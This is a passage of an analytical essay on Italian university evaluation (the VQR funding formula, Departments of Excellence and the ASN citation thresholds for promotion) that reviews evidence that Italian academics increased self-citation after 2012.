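The Departments of Excellence scheme works differently, because a department either wins a large grant or gets nothing. Law 232/2016 created the scheme for departments of state universities, and each round lasts five years. The €271 million in the MUR decree pays for the fourth year of the 2023–2027 round.

ANVUR first ranks departments on an index calculated from their staff's VQR scores. To calculate it, ANVUR compares each researcher's scores with national scores in the same narrow discipline, so that a history department does not have to outscore physicists. It then works out how the department would rank against imaginary departments with the same mix of disciplines. The top 350 departments may apply, with at most 15 from one university. A committee chooses 180 winners, giving up to 70 points for the index and up to 30 for the department's development plan.

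Dividing €271 million by 180 gives each winning department an average of €1.5 million a year, or €7.5 million over the round, though the actual amount depends on the department's size and field. Under the premium share, a better grade for one article brings the university about €3,000 a year. In this scheme, the same improvement could bring millions to a department at the edge of the winning group, but it brings nothing to one well inside or well outside that group.

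Few departments can know in advance that a single paper will decide the result, so everyone who thinks it might be close is tempted to game the scores. The money is also reserved for the winning department, so colleagues can more easily see what their scores earned. Although the scheme awards funding, its incentives resemble those of the ASN's promotion thresholds, where falling just short also means getting nothing. This makes the scheme a better first place to look for gaming under the VQR than the proportional formula. However, it began only with the 2018–2022 round, so it cannot explain a change in citation habits around 2012.

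### How the incentive reaches researchers

A university that wants better scores has to persuade individual researchers to care about them. ANVUR helps by ranking departments within each field to inform universities' governing bodies. Universities also teach their staff the rules. Slides from the Università di Padova explain the scoring formula term by term, and Università di Urbino's *Guida pratica degli strumenti Uniurb* (2024) covers the upcoming VQR and a system that supports the evaluation of scientific output.

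Some universities also assess individual researchers. Under rules from the Università di Trieste (2024), an evaluation committee checks each researcher against a minimum productivity index. Researchers have two weeks to report publications that seem to be weighted incorrectly, and the university's audit office then recalculates the results. This index differs from the VQR, which considers at most four works per person and rewards quality over volume. A researcher assessed under both has reason to publish a few excellent papers for the VQR and enough papers of any kind to meet Trieste's minimum.

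The ministry itself also ties some university funding to the ASN. The 2026 decree gives universities €189 million for postgraduate scholarships and distributes 30% of it, about €57 million, according to whether the professors and researchers who supervise PhD programmes reach the ASN's publication and citation thresholds. For each of three indicators, a supervisor earns the university 0.4 points for reaching the associate professor's threshold, 0.8 for the full professor's and 1.2 for the one required of ASN committee members.

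A university gains funding if a full professor's citation count passes the highest threshold, so comparing full professors with junior scholars is an even weaker way to separate the two links. But the sum is small compared with the premium share, and other criteria decide most of the scholarship money.

### Should the money follow the scores more closely?

The formula distributes money almost exactly in proportion to staff numbers. Bellocchi and colleagues compared the universities' VQR funding indicator with their numbers of permanent academics and found that size explains 99.6% of the variation. They conclude that Italy could have got the same result by counting professors instead of grading a vast number of publications. Canfora's *Research quality needs to be re-evaluated to avoid regression* found that size explains 99.4% of the variation in *Q* alone. Ranking universities by *Q* instead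 of by staff numbers moves them by only 1.3 places on average.

These figures are compatible with quality having a noticeable effect on each university's budget. The formula multiplies size by quality, and universities differ far more in size. Sapienza is about twenty times the size of the University of Sannio, and no two universities differ that much in research quality. A rough calculation using the spread of sizes in the 2026 tables shows that size would explain 99.4% to 99.6% of the variation in funding if universities typically stood 4% to 5% above or below average quality. For Verona, a 5% difference in quality is worth about €1.3 million a year.

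Bellocchi and colleagues are right that the VQR hardly changes which universities get the big grants. But the correlation does not show that universities lack a reason to improve, since large and small universities gain about the same amount from one better paper in the same field. The modest stakes and the floor better explain a weak incentive.

Canfora, who teaches at Sannio, sees the correlation as good news. He thinks the most likely explanation is that quality is spread fairly evenly across Italian universities, and that a country that invests so little in them should support them all instead of favoring a few of the best. The correlation doesn't show that quality is evenly spread, because it would be high even if universities differed moderately. His policy conclusion could still be right. If universities differ by only a few percent, moving large sums between them would badly harm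 those that lose money over a small difference in performance.

Bellocchi and colleagues would prefer to make the reward for quality visible. They suggest giving *R* more weight and perhaps rewarding universities that improve on their own past results. Alternatively, the ministry could divide one sum by quality alone and another by openly stated needs such as staff and student numbers. They also warn that rewards distort the system when total funding does not grow, because the winners' money then comes from the other universities and helps those already ahead stay ahead.

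The case for concentrating money in high-scoring universities would be strongest if an extra euro produced more good research there than at low-scoring ones. VQR scores measure what researchers achieved with the money, laboratories and colleagues they already had, not what they would achieve with more. A struggling department might make better use of a new microscope than a rich one that already has several.

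Tying more money to the scores would also increase the reward for gaming them. If the ministry multiplied the payment for differences in quality by five, moving an article from "standard" to "excellent" would bring in about €14,500 a year instead of €2,900, whether the researchers had done better work or only made it look better to the panel.

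## How citation thresholds became a condition for promotion

Under the ASN, scholars in the sciences normally had to beat two numerical thresholds, at least one of them based on citations, before they could apply for a post as a professor. A small change in a citation count could therefore decide whether a scholar had any chance of becoming a professor, whereas a better VQR grade for one article earns a university a few thousand euros a year.

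### From application to post

An assistant professor of chemistry who wanted to become an associate professor applied to the ministry for a qualification for one field and rank. The application included a CV, a list of publications and the full text of up to 12 of them. ANVUR calculated three indicators from the list and compared them with the thresholds for that field and rank. A national committee of five then assessed the application and decided whether to grant the qualification. In the first round, each committee had four full professors from Italian universities and one professor from abroad.

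Franchini points out in *The New System for Recruiting Professors in Italian Universities* that the law did not limit how many candidates could qualify. One chemist's success in the ASN therefore did not take a pass away from another, whereas universities compete for shares of the VQR money. A pass was originally valid for four years, later extended to six. A candidate who failed could not try again in the same field, at the same rank or a higher one, for two years. Parliament later cut the wait to one year.

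Passing only allowed the chemist to enter a separate competition for a post. A university advertised the post and compared the applicants' publications, CVs and teaching under its own rules. Law 240/2010 allowed professors who already held the rank and scholars in equivalent posts abroad to compete without the qualification (MUR, 2010).

For senior assistant professors, the ASN came much closer to guaranteeing a job. *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2020) describes this new post as a three-year contract that led to an associate professorship if the holder had the ASN and met the other requirements. Holders did not have to compete with other applicants at the end of the contract, but they could not get the permanent post without the ASN.

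### Three indicators and a moving bar

The indicators used citations in the sciences, medicine, most of engineering and psychology. In the humanities, law, economics and the other social sciences, they used only counts of publications, because the citation databases covered those fields poorly.

| | Fields with citation indicators | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| First indicator | Journal articles | Books |
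| Second indicator | Citations | Journal articles and book chapters |
| Third indicator | h-index | Articles in "class A" journals, which ANVUR listed as the best in the field |
| Thresholds to pass in 2012 | Two of three | One of three |
| Thresholds to pass from 2016 | Two of three | Two of three |

Two of the three science indicators involve citations, so nobody could pass two without passing a citation threshold. A candidate with few articles, however, could pass on citations and the h-index alone. To prevent this, ANVUR's *Criteri e parametri di valutazione dei candidati e dei commissari* (2011) proposed requiring every science candidate to pass the threshold for articles and one of the other two. It also proposed citation indicators for most of economics and statistics. The ministry's decree of June 2012 (MIUR, 2012) adopted neither proposal.

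The first thresholds were the median scores of current professors. To qualify as a full professor of chemistry, a candidate had to score higher than the middle full professor in the field on two of the three indicators. For candidates for associate professor, the thresholds were the medians of associate professors.

About a third of Italy's academics were due to retire between 2015 and 2020, and ANVUR feared that hiring so many replacements quickly would lower standards. It explained in 2011 that it preferred a median to a fixed number because a median would rise as better-published people became professors. But the next median would also rise if successful candidates padded their citation counts, and honest candidates would then need more citations to pass it.

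A median also guarantees that about half of the existing professors don't exceed it. Marzolla (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of the Italian National Scientific Qualification*, remarks that this would be true even if they were all Nobel laureates. In 15 fields, the thresholds for associate professor were stricter than those for full professor, being at least as high on every indicator and higher on at least one. In 36 fields outside the sciences, at least one of the medians for full professor was zero. Candidates in those fields needed to exceed only one median, so if the median for books was zero, one book was enough to meet the requirement.

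Nobody outside ANVUR could check the medians, because the agency did not publish the lists of publications behind them. It released a second set of medians to correct errors in the first.

In 2016, the ministry replaced the medians with threshold values that it set after a proposal from ANVUR. Under MIUR's *Regolamento recante criteri e parametri per la valutazione dei candidati* (2016), a candidate had to reach a threshold rather than exceed it. The new rules counted citations to publications from the last 15 years for full professors and the last 10 for associate professors.

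### What the committees added

Candidates who passed the thresholds always had to satisfy a committee as well, which judged their publications and wider record, such as research grants and editorial work. In 2012 the decree also let a committee approve candidates who missed the thresholds, if it gave its reasons. The 2016 rules removed this discretion and required candidates to reach two thresholds.

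The 2012 round drew 59,148 applications in 184 fields, 109 of which used citation indicators, according to *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021). Marzolla's count of applications is one higher, but he found only 39,583 different names because many people applied more than once. The committees approved 42.8% of the applications.

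Of the applications that met the threshold requirement, 52.8% succeeded, compared with 9.2% of the others. In 69 fields, no candidate below the requirement qualified. Part of the gap in success rates probably reflects the quality of the candidates rather than the threshold itself. The first group included outstanding scholars and the second included very weak ones, so a committee that had never seen the indicators would probably also have preferred the first group. Comparing candidates just above the threshold with those just below it would give a better estimate of its effect. The committees did more than check the numbers, since they rejected nearly half of the applications that met the requirement.

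The committees also differed greatly in how strict they were. The committee for genetics and microbiology approved 15% of applications, and the one for ear, nose and throat medicine approved 81%. Marzolla doubts that the candidates in one field could have been so much better than those in another.

The workload gave committees a reason to rely on the indicators. The committee for applied medical technologies received 1,164 applications and initially had two months to assess them. If every candidate had sent the maximum number of publications, each member would have had 18,486 to read. The ministry extended the deadlines, and the first round ran from November 2012 to August 2014. *Assessing evaluation procedures for individual researchers* (Marzolla, 2015) found that the quality of the committees' final reports varied considerably.

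Committee members had to meet thresholds too. To enter the draw for a seat, a full professor in the sciences had to exceed the median for full professors in the field on two of the three indicators. From 2016, committee members faced stricter thresholds than candidates for full professor.

### Self-citations counted

The most consequential choice was to count self-citations, which let researchers raise their indicators just by citing their own work. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich call this a remarkable peculiarity of the Italian system in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*. Peroni and colleagues confirm that the 2012 rules did not exclude self-citations.

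Suppose the chemist needs an h-index of 12. Eleven of the chemist's papers have at least 12 citations each, and a twelfth has 10, so the h-index is 11. The chemist then publishes two new papers that both cite the twelfth, which brings it to 12 citations and raises the h-index to 12. The chemist now meets the threshold, although no other scientist has found the work more useful.

The chemist needs two new papers because databases count each citing paper only once, however often it mentions the earlier work. But an active chemist will publish two papers anyway, and adding a reference to each takes a minute. The two references also raise total citations, another of the three indicators.

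The real calculation in 2012 was more complicated. According to ANVUR's *Documento di accompagnamento* (2012), the agency looked up each paper in two databases, Web of Science and its competitor Scopus, and used the higher citation count. To avoid penalising younger candidates, it used a version of the h-index that gives more weight to citations of recent papers. A paper published in year *y* with *C* citations received an adjusted count of

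*S* = 4*C* / (2012 − *y* + 1)

A citation to a 2011 paper therefore counted as two, and one to a 2005 paper counted as half. If the chemist's twelfth paper was from 2011 and had five citations, its adjusted count was 10, and one self-citation would have raised it to 12. If it was from 2005 and had 20 citations, its adjusted count was also 10, but the chemist would have needed four more citations to reach 12. Researchers already tend to cite their recent papers most, so the adjustment gave extra weight to the papers that were easiest to self-cite without attracting attention. The 2016 rules went back to the ordinary h-index.

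Adjusting for age also let candidates gain by leaving publications out. For the citation indicator, ANVUR divided a candidate's citations by the number of years since their first publication. A scholar with 300 citations who first published in 2000 would have had 300/13, or about 23 a year. If that first paper had no citations and the next appeared in 2003, leaving the first off the list would have raised the figure to 300/10, or 30 a year. Marzolla notes that candidates could raise their indicators this way by accident or on purpose. The fixed time windows introduced in 2016 removed this advantage.

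Excluding self-citations would not have made the indicators safe from gaming, since two colleagues can agree to cite each other. Such agreements need willing partners, though, and any of them might reveal the arrangement. A scholar who adds self-citations needs no help and breaks no rule, and the references look like the ordinary ones that every researcher makes. Abramo and colleagues estimate how much gaming to expect by considering the benefit, the effort or expense, the risk of discovery, the penalty and the ethics of the scientific community. Adding self-citations took almost no effort, and it was hard to prove that any particular reference was there only to raise a score.

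The VQR's citation indicators also included self-citations, so the funding link rewarded them to some extent. However, the first VQR stopped counting citations less than two months after the call went out, so researchers who reacted to the call had almost no time to publish papers with extra self-citations and could only hope to influence later rounds.

### A threshold compared with a proportional formula

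Imagine two ways to reward scholars for citations. Under the first, anyone who reaches 250 citations receives a prize worth €100,000. Under the second, every citation is worth €400, so a scholar with 250 citations receives the same amount. The value of two extra citations depends on the rule and on how many the scholar already has:

| Citations so far | Prize at 250 citations | €400 per citation |
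|---|---|---|
| 100 | €0 | €800 |
| 248 | €100,000 | €800 |
| 600 | €0 | €800 |

Two more citations can let a scholar just below the threshold meet this condition for promotion, but they make no difference to scholars further below it or already above it. The proportional formula gives every scholar the same small benefit for those two citations.

The cost of adding a citation dishonestly, including effort and the risk to one's reputation, determines which rule leads to more gaming. If the cost is €1,000, nobody games the proportional formula, because each citation brings in only €400. Under the threshold rule, gaming is worthwhile for anyone fewer than 100 citations short. If the cost is only €100, everyone has a reason to game the proportional formula and nobody has a reason to stop. Under the threshold rule, everyone below 250 citations then has a reason to game, but they stop once they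 reach 250, and scholars already above it don't game. A threshold concentrates gaming among fewer people and limits how much each of them does, but it can induce gaming that would be too costly or risky under a proportional rule.

The ASN rewarded crossing the threshold less sharply than the imaginary prize did. A candidate who crossed it still had to convince the committee and then win a post. Citations above the threshold also kept some value because, as Baccini and colleagues point out, the university committees that chose among qualified applicants had to consider citation measures too. When the thresholds were medians, nobody knew exactly how high the next ones would be, so a scholar slightly above the current median had reason to build up a margin, especially as failing meant a two-year wait.

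The VQR is not purely proportional. In the first round, one extra citation could move an article into a higher citation band, although this hardly changed the university's budget.

### Who should be expected to game

If scholars responded to the ASN's incentives, self-citation should have risen most among assistant and associate professors in the 109 citation fields who were below a threshold or only slightly above it. It should have risen less among associate professors who had already qualified for the next rank, and among full professors, who could gain only a committee seat. In their study of how citations changed after 2012, Abramo and colleagues also expected a smaller rise among full professors and among associate professors who had qualified in the first round, but they did not separate scholars by their distance from the thresholds.

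Historians and lawyers could gain in the ASN by publishing more books and chapters, or by getting articles into class A journals. The ASN gave them no reason to cite themselves more.

The VQR gave universities little reason to press junior staff harder than senior staff, so if self-citation rose equally at every rank, the VQR or some wider change in publishing would be a more likely cause than the ASN.

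The ministry issued the ASN criteria in June 2012. Abramo and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to write a paper with inflated self-citations and get it through review and into print in under six months, so they expected the first effects in papers published from January 2013. Those papers came too late to help candidates in the 2012 round, but they could help candidates in later rounds. However, readers of ANVUR's proposal had known since June 2011 that citations would probably count, and some may have started inflating their self-citations before the ministry issued the criteria.

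## What happened to citations after the thresholds

After 2012, Italian professors cited their own work more often, and Italian research got more of its citations from inside the country than research in similar countries did. Several teams have measured these changes with different data, and they disagree about how much of the increase the ASN caused and how much was gaming.

### A country that cited itself more

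A citation club is hard to find in one scholar's record. If two chemists agree to cite each other, neither one's self-citation count goes up. But the citations stay inside Italy, so Baccini and colleagues looked for clubs and ordinary self-citation together by calculating each country's inwardness:

*I* = 100 × *S* / *C*

*C* is the number of citations to the country's publications from a given year. *S* is the number of those citations that come from publications sharing at least one country with the cited work. If Italy's publications from one year have 1,000 citations and 250 of them count toward *S*, Italy's inwardness for that year is 25%.

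High inwardness is not a sign of misconduct. The United States scores highest partly because it has so many researchers who can cite one another. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked at changes over time in the eleven rich countries known as the G10, using the Scopus database. Some of their results, in percentage points:

| | Change 2000–2008 | Change 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
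| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Mean of all eleven | 1.24 | 3.98 |

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000 to 30.73% in 2016, moving it from sixth to second among the eleven countries. In the other ten, inwardness rose by an average of only 3.55 percentage points between 2008 and 2016. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields, all except physics and astronomy, earth sciences, nursing and multidisciplinary research.

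The ten-point increase overstates the change, as two members of the team later explained. Researchers tend to cite their own papers soon after publication, while citations from others take longer to arrive. Papers from 2016 had far less time than those from 2000 to collect citations from others, so inwardness was bound to look higher for recent years in every country. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, corrected for this by counting only the citations that papers received in their year of publication and the year after. On that measure, the share of citations from a country's own researchers fell over time in most of the 50 countries they studied.

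Baccini and Petrovich still found that Italy was the only G10 country with an unusual trend, and that it began to diverge from the others in 2010. But it was not among the three countries (Indonesia, Russia and Ukraine) where the share clearly turned from falling to rising. Italy seems unusual mainly because it stopped following the decline in comparable countries. The first study's comparison between countries holds after the correction, because the shorter time for collecting citations affected all eleven.

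### Could collaboration or specialisation explain it?

International collaboration can raise inwardness without any change in how people cite. If an Italian and a French chemist write a paper together, a later citation from any French laboratory counts toward Italy's inwardness, because both papers have an author in France. A boom in joint papers would therefore look like a country citing itself. Baccini and colleagues found no unusual increase in the share of Italian publications with foreign co-authors. By the end of the period, Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration and the highest inwardness among the European countries in the group. These findings are good evidence that collaboration was not the cause.

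If Italian researchers had specialised in narrower topics, fewer people would have been working on each topic, and researchers would have had good reason to cite themselves and their Italian colleagues more. Baccini and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence against this explanation, but they argue that it is implausible because researchers in most fields would have had to narrow their interests suddenly, at the same time, and only in Italy.

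After rejecting both explanations, they conclude that strategic citation is the most likely one left. That conclusion depends on having considered every plausible explanation, and they omit at least one. Scholars who learn that citations count may become more careful about crediting their own relevant work, which would raise inwardness without any improper citation.

The ASN thresholds alone do not predict where inwardness rose most. Italy had the largest increase in economics, the social sciences and the humanities, where the ASN did not use citations, but not in physics, where it did. However, the results for the humanities and social sciences are weak because Scopus covers Italian work in those fields poorly.

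Abramo and colleagues object to the measure for several reasons. It counts citations from a co-author's country even when the co-author had nothing to do with them. It can rise while self-citations fall, if total citations fall faster. It also includes company researchers and others who never needed the ASN. They further object that the study makes no statistical adjustment for other influences on citation.

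The first objection became much weaker in 2023, when Baccini and Petrovich calculated a narrower rate that counts a citation only if the same author from the country in question wrote both papers. Italy was an outlier on that rate too, and by the end of the period it had the highest in the G10. Including people outside universities would, if anything, make an effect of the ASN harder to see. The lack of adjustment is a more serious problem, and solving it requires data on individual researchers.

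### An increase that started too early

Italy's inwardness began to rise faster than other countries' around 2010, but the ministry issued the ASN criteria only in June 2012. Baccini and colleagues respond that each citation counts toward the year the cited paper was published. If a chemist in Italy publishes a paper in 2013 that cites their own 2010 paper, the citation raises Italy's figure for 2010. A change in behaviour in 2013 would therefore look like an increase that began a few years earlier.

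The 2023 study's two-year citation window helps test this explanation. The figure for 2010 includes only citations from papers published in 2010 and 2011, and papers from 2013 cannot affect any figure before 2012. Baccini and Petrovich still date the divergence to 2010. Dating the start of a trend from a graph is imprecise, but the delay in counting citations does not seem to explain all of the early increase.

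The VQR cannot explain it either, since ANVUR opened the first round in November 2011. Peroni and colleagues suggest that some researchers reacted to early drafts of the reform, which scholars and politicians had discussed for years before it took effect. That is possible, but almost any increase would support the theory if increases before 2012 count as anticipation of the ASN and later ones count as a response to it.

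The study by Abramo and colleagues gives a clearer date because it assigns each self-citation to the year of the citing paper. Their separate estimates for each year show that self-citation jumped in 2013, when they expected the first papers written with the ASN criteria in mind to appear. Professors may have begun to change how they cited earlier, but the jump is the best evidence from timing that the ASN had an effect.

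### What individual professors did

Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds and compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017. They counted a citation as a self-citation only when the professor was an author of both papers. A broader definition counts any citation between papers that share an author. In Norwegian data that they cite, the self-citation rate is 11% under the narrow definition and 21% under the broad one.

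Self-citations per publication rose from 1.74 to 2.00. They rose in every discipline, by 50% in civil engineering but by only 9% in chemistry. Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a professor who has published more papers has more to cite. Abramo and colleagues therefore fitted a model that, in simplified form, is

log(*θ*) = *β* × *Post* + controls + *v*

*θ* is a professor's self-citations per publication in a given year, and *Post* is 0 up to 2012 and 1 from 2013. The controls include the number of recent papers the professor could cite, the number of co-authors, foreign co-authors, the professor's range of subjects, rank, gender, field and region. The last term, *v*, covers lasting differences between professors, such as a habit of self-citation. The estimated e^*β* is 1.095, which means self-citations per publication were 9.5% higher from 2013. At the earlier average of 1.74,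 that is about one extra self-citation for every six publications.

The model has no foreign control group, but it includes a smooth curve for the calendar year, which removes gradual changes such as a worldwide growth in reference lists. The 9.5% is the step that remains in 2013. Any other sudden change that year, such as a change in the database, would look the same as an effect of the ASN. The curve may also hide part of the effect, because it would remove much of the professors' response if they adapted slowly.

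The sample probably also makes the effect look smaller than it was. It includes only people who held a university post in every year from 2001 to 2017, so even its assistant professors had been working at universities for more than a decade when the ASN began. It leaves out young researchers on temporary contracts, who had the most to gain.

### Who increased self-citation most?

Abramo and colleagues also estimated the increase separately for four groups, according to rank and the result of the 2012 ASN round:

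| Group | What the ASN could still do for them | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified | Open the way to the next rank | 15.0% |
| Full professors | Nothing, except a possible committee seat | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors who had qualified | Open the way to full professor later | 4.2% |
| Associate professors who had qualified | Nothing more | 3.3% |

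The top and bottom rows fit the threshold prediction well. People who still needed to pass increased their self-citations most, and associate professors who already had the last qualification they needed increased theirs least. This gap is hard to attribute to the VQR, which rewarded universities for good scores whether or not the author had passed the ASN.

The thresholds do not account for the increase among full professors, which was three times that of the associate professors who had qualified. Committee seats can explain only a little of it, since the 2012 round had 436 seats for Italian professors in the citation fields and the sample alone contains about 5,800 full professors. The VQR, general concern about metrics, or a change unrelated to either reform could have affected them.

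Co-authorship may also have spread the effect. Suppose a junior chemist who needs citations writes a paper with a full professor and cites an earlier paper that the two wrote together. The reference counts as a self-citation for both, though only the junior chemist had a reason to add it. Abramo and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

If the 9.9% increase among full professors had nothing to do with the ASN, the extra effect on those who had not qualified is 4.6% (1.150 / 1.099 = 1.046), much smaller than 15%. If full professors were partly responding to the ASN themselves, or to co-authors who were, 4.6% is too low.

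Comparing those who passed with those who failed has a further problem, because citations, including self-citations, helped decide who passed in 2012. After adjustment for the controls, the professors who qualified had cited themselves about a quarter more than those who did not. Some of them had probably had unusually high years and would have fallen back toward their normal level anyway, while some who failed would have risen from unusually low years. This would widen the gap between the two groups after 2012 even if nobody had reacted to the ASN. Comparing scholars by their distance from a threshold before anyone knew the criteria would avoid part of the problem.

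Abramo and colleagues also report that 41.1% of the 14,259 professors for whom they could calculate a change did not increase their self-citation rate. They did not adjust this figure for the controls. Self-citation rates vary from year to year, so even without any reform, roughly half of the professors' rates would have risen and half fallen. The figure therefore doesn't show how many professors responded to the ASN. Some of the 41.1% may have added self-citations that kept a falling rate from falling further, and many of those whose rates rose may have done nothing unusual.

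### Fields where citations did not count

*Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) compares fields with and without citation thresholds. It covers 886 scientists from 2002 to 2014 in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, where the ASN counted citations, and in applied economics, where it did not.

The team gives the main figures in a summary for a general audience, Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues' *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*. In applied economics, self-citations did not increase significantly. The increases it reports for the other three fields between 2011 and 2014, in self-citations per article, are much larger than the average that Abramo and colleagues found:

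| | Assistant professors | Associate professors | Full professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering | +179% (+0.85) | +91% (+0.63) | +43% (+0.55) |
| Psychiatry | +73% (+1.88) | +61% (+1.24) | (not given) |
| Genetics | +33% (+0.75) | (not given) | (not given) |

The 179% increase among assistant professors in managerial engineering looks large because they started from about half a self-citation per article. In absolute terms, assistant professors in psychiatry added more than twice as many.

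In all three fields with citation thresholds, self-citation grew more among scientists with relatively few citations. This is more direct evidence for the threshold explanation than the differences between ranks, because less-cited scientists were more likely to be below a threshold. The differences between ranks in managerial engineering are also in the expected direction, although self-citation rose among full professors there too.

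Applied economics is a useful control for worldwide changes in publishing, but it cannot separate the effects of the ASN from those of the VQR. The first VQR graded economics articles by their journal, so economists had little reason to collect citations under either system. The study also covers only three of the 109 fields with citation thresholds, and its single comparison field has its own publishing habits. Its direct evidence is strong for those three fields, but the increases may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

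Peroni and colleagues covered many more disciplines in less detail. They collected 35,673 articles from Elsevier journals, each with at least one author who had applied in the 2012 ASN round, and extracted nearly 1.4 million references. They used the broad definition of self-citation, counting any citation where the citing and cited articles shared an author's surname. This method could confuse two people with the same surname, but a check of 100 randomly chosen cases found no such mistakes. ANVUR paid for part of the work.

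The average number of self-citations per article was 2.36 up to 2012 and 3.18 from 2013 to mid-2016. Longer reference lists explain much of the growth over the decades. Based on the study's totals, self-citations made up 6.9% of references up to 2008 and 6.4% from 2009 to 2016.

The change between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016 is harder to dismiss. Self-citations per article rose by about 30%, from 2.45 to 3.18. Baccini and Petrovich cite an estimate that reference lists grow by 1.8% a year worldwide, which would add only about 7% in four years. But Peroni and colleagues did not adjust for the number of authors or for how many earlier papers the authors could cite, and either could explain part of the remaining increase.

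To separate the effect of the ASN from existing trends, one study fitted a straight line to the yearly averages before 2013, extended it to 2016 and compared it with the actual averages. It did this once with data starting in 1957 and once with data starting in 2009. It concludes that the ASN probably caused an increase in 10 of 24 disciplines: arts and humanities, chemical engineering, decision sciences, engineering, materials science, mathematics, pharmacology, psychology, social sciences and veterinary science.

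The results for four of the ten disciplines are doubtful. The result for arts and humanities depends on nine articles published after 2012, and the ASN did not count citations there or in most of the social sciences. Peroni and colleagues suggest that scholars in these disciplines picked up the habit from the sciences, but an increase among people with no incentive could just as well point to a cause other than the ASN. In materials science, the average in the longer comparison rose only from 2.44 to 2.45, and in pharmacology it fell. The evidence from the other six disciplines is better. In engineering, for example, self-citations per article rose from 1.57 to 3.01, and Baccini and colleagues mention a separate study of Italian engineers that found an unusual peak in 2013.

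### Chance, a minority and the scientific elite

When the inwardness study appeared in 2019, John Ioannidis, who studies research methods and helped compile a database of the world's most-cited scientists, told *Nature* that the effect was not extreme and could be due to chance. If it was real, he added, a minority of researchers might be responsible.

The increases are unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.5% increase among professors is seven times its standard error, and studies with different data, definitions and samples all found increases. The studies could still all be wrong about the cause.

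A minority of professors may still account for the rise in average self-citation. Abramo and colleagues found that only 22 of 14,259 professors had increased their self-citation rate by an extreme amount, too few to explain the rise. But if one professor in ten had added 1.7 self-citations to every paper and the rest had changed nothing, the average would have risen by about as much as it did, and none of those professors would have looked extreme.

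Ioannidis's remark prompted D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, to look at the Italians in that database. The list for 2017 contains about 106,000 scientists, 2,303 of them Italian. The typical Italian had one self-citation for about every seven citations from others, much like the typical German, French or Japanese scientist. D'Antuono and Ciavarella concluded that self-citation was not a significant problem among Italy's scientific elite.

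This is weak evidence about the ASN, because elite scientists rarely needed more citations to reach a threshold set at the middle of their field. D'Antuono and Ciavarella think the increase was probably concentrated among less-cited researchers, which is what we would expect if the thresholds caused it. They also compared the 2017 list with one that covers whole careers and found no increase among Italians. But many of the same citations count in both lists, so this is a poor substitute for comparing the years before and after 2012.

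Their data also contain a striking difference between Italy and the other countries. They counted the scientists whose self-citations at least equalled their citations from everyone else:

| | Scientists on the list | With self-citations at least equal to others' citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2,303 | 48 | 2.08% |
| Japan | 2,674 | 15 | 0.56% |
| Germany | 5,225 | 26 | 0.50% |
| France | 2,193 | 8 | 0.36% |
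| United Kingdom | 9,467 | 26 | 0.27% |
| United States | 42,455 | 90 | 0.21% |

The Italian figure is almost certainly statistically significant, although D'Antuono and Ciavarella say they do not know whether it is. At the combined rate of the other five countries, Italy would have had about six such scientists instead of 48. The 48 ranked low among the Italians on the list, which again suggests that the behaviour was more common further from the top.

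Some of the 48 may have done nothing unusual, because the database uses the broad definition of self-citation. Abramo and colleagues checked one Italian on the list with a recorded self-citation rate of 92%. The rate fell below 25% when they counted only citations from the researcher's own papers, and most of the other citations came from a prolific co-author. But the database applies the broad definition to every country, so it would explain Italy's high figure only if such cases were much more common there.

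### Did countries with similar rules diverge?

If rewards for citations change how researchers cite, the same change should appear in other countries with such rewards. Baccini and Petrovich compared trends in 50 countries and found twelve that stood out on both of their measures: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. They then examined the research policies of these twelve and found that all had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations.

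Some other countries' rules resemble Italy's ASN. In 2011, Romania began considering publications and citations when hiring and promoting academics. Indonesia introduced a national score in 2017 that combines papers, citations and the h-index, and uses it in decisions about grants, promotions and salaries. Critics soon reported that some top scorers had cited themselves excessively or formed networks to cite one another. Colombia's and Thailand's policies are less similar. Colombia has tied professors' pay to their publications since 2002, and Thailand's policy mainly encouraged universities to climb international rankings.

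Belgium, Croatia and Sweden use citation indicators to fund universities but show no unusual trend. Baccini and Petrovich infer that a reward changes behaviour more when it affects a researcher's own career or pay than when it enters a complicated formula for the university's budget. This suggests that the ASN changed Italian researchers' behaviour more than the VQR did.

The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is incomplete, because Baccini and Petrovich traced the policy histories only of the countries that stood out. Many of the other 38 may also have rewarded individual researchers for publications or citations without any visible effect. To find out, someone would have to classify the policies of all 50 countries without knowing their citation trends, and then check whether career rewards predict a divergence. Until then, the comparison shows that Italy is not unique, but it doesn't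 show how often rules like the ASN produce such a change.

The same study's broader rate includes citations between Italians who never write together, which its narrower rate excludes. If citation clubs had spread widely, the gap between the two rates should have grown, but Baccini and Petrovich place Italy among the countries where it stayed stable. The gap also depends on international collaboration, so the test is crude, but it shows no sign that clubs spread widely.

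Peroni and colleagues took a more direct approach, counting citations to the work of an author's co-authors. They found almost no change between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016, but they couldn't reliably identify enough authors to draw a conclusion. Italian scholars may have formed citation clubs in response to the ASN, but the evidence for an increase in self-citation is much better.

### Gaming or honest credit?

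Suppose a chemist develops a laboratory method in 2009 and uses it in every later paper. Before the ASN begins in 2012, she often describes the method without citing the 2009 paper, because everyone in the field knows it. Afterward, she cites it every time. The references are accurate and help readers, but she adds them because citations now count. Abramo and colleagues point out that their data cannot distinguish references like these from ones that contribute nothing to the paper.

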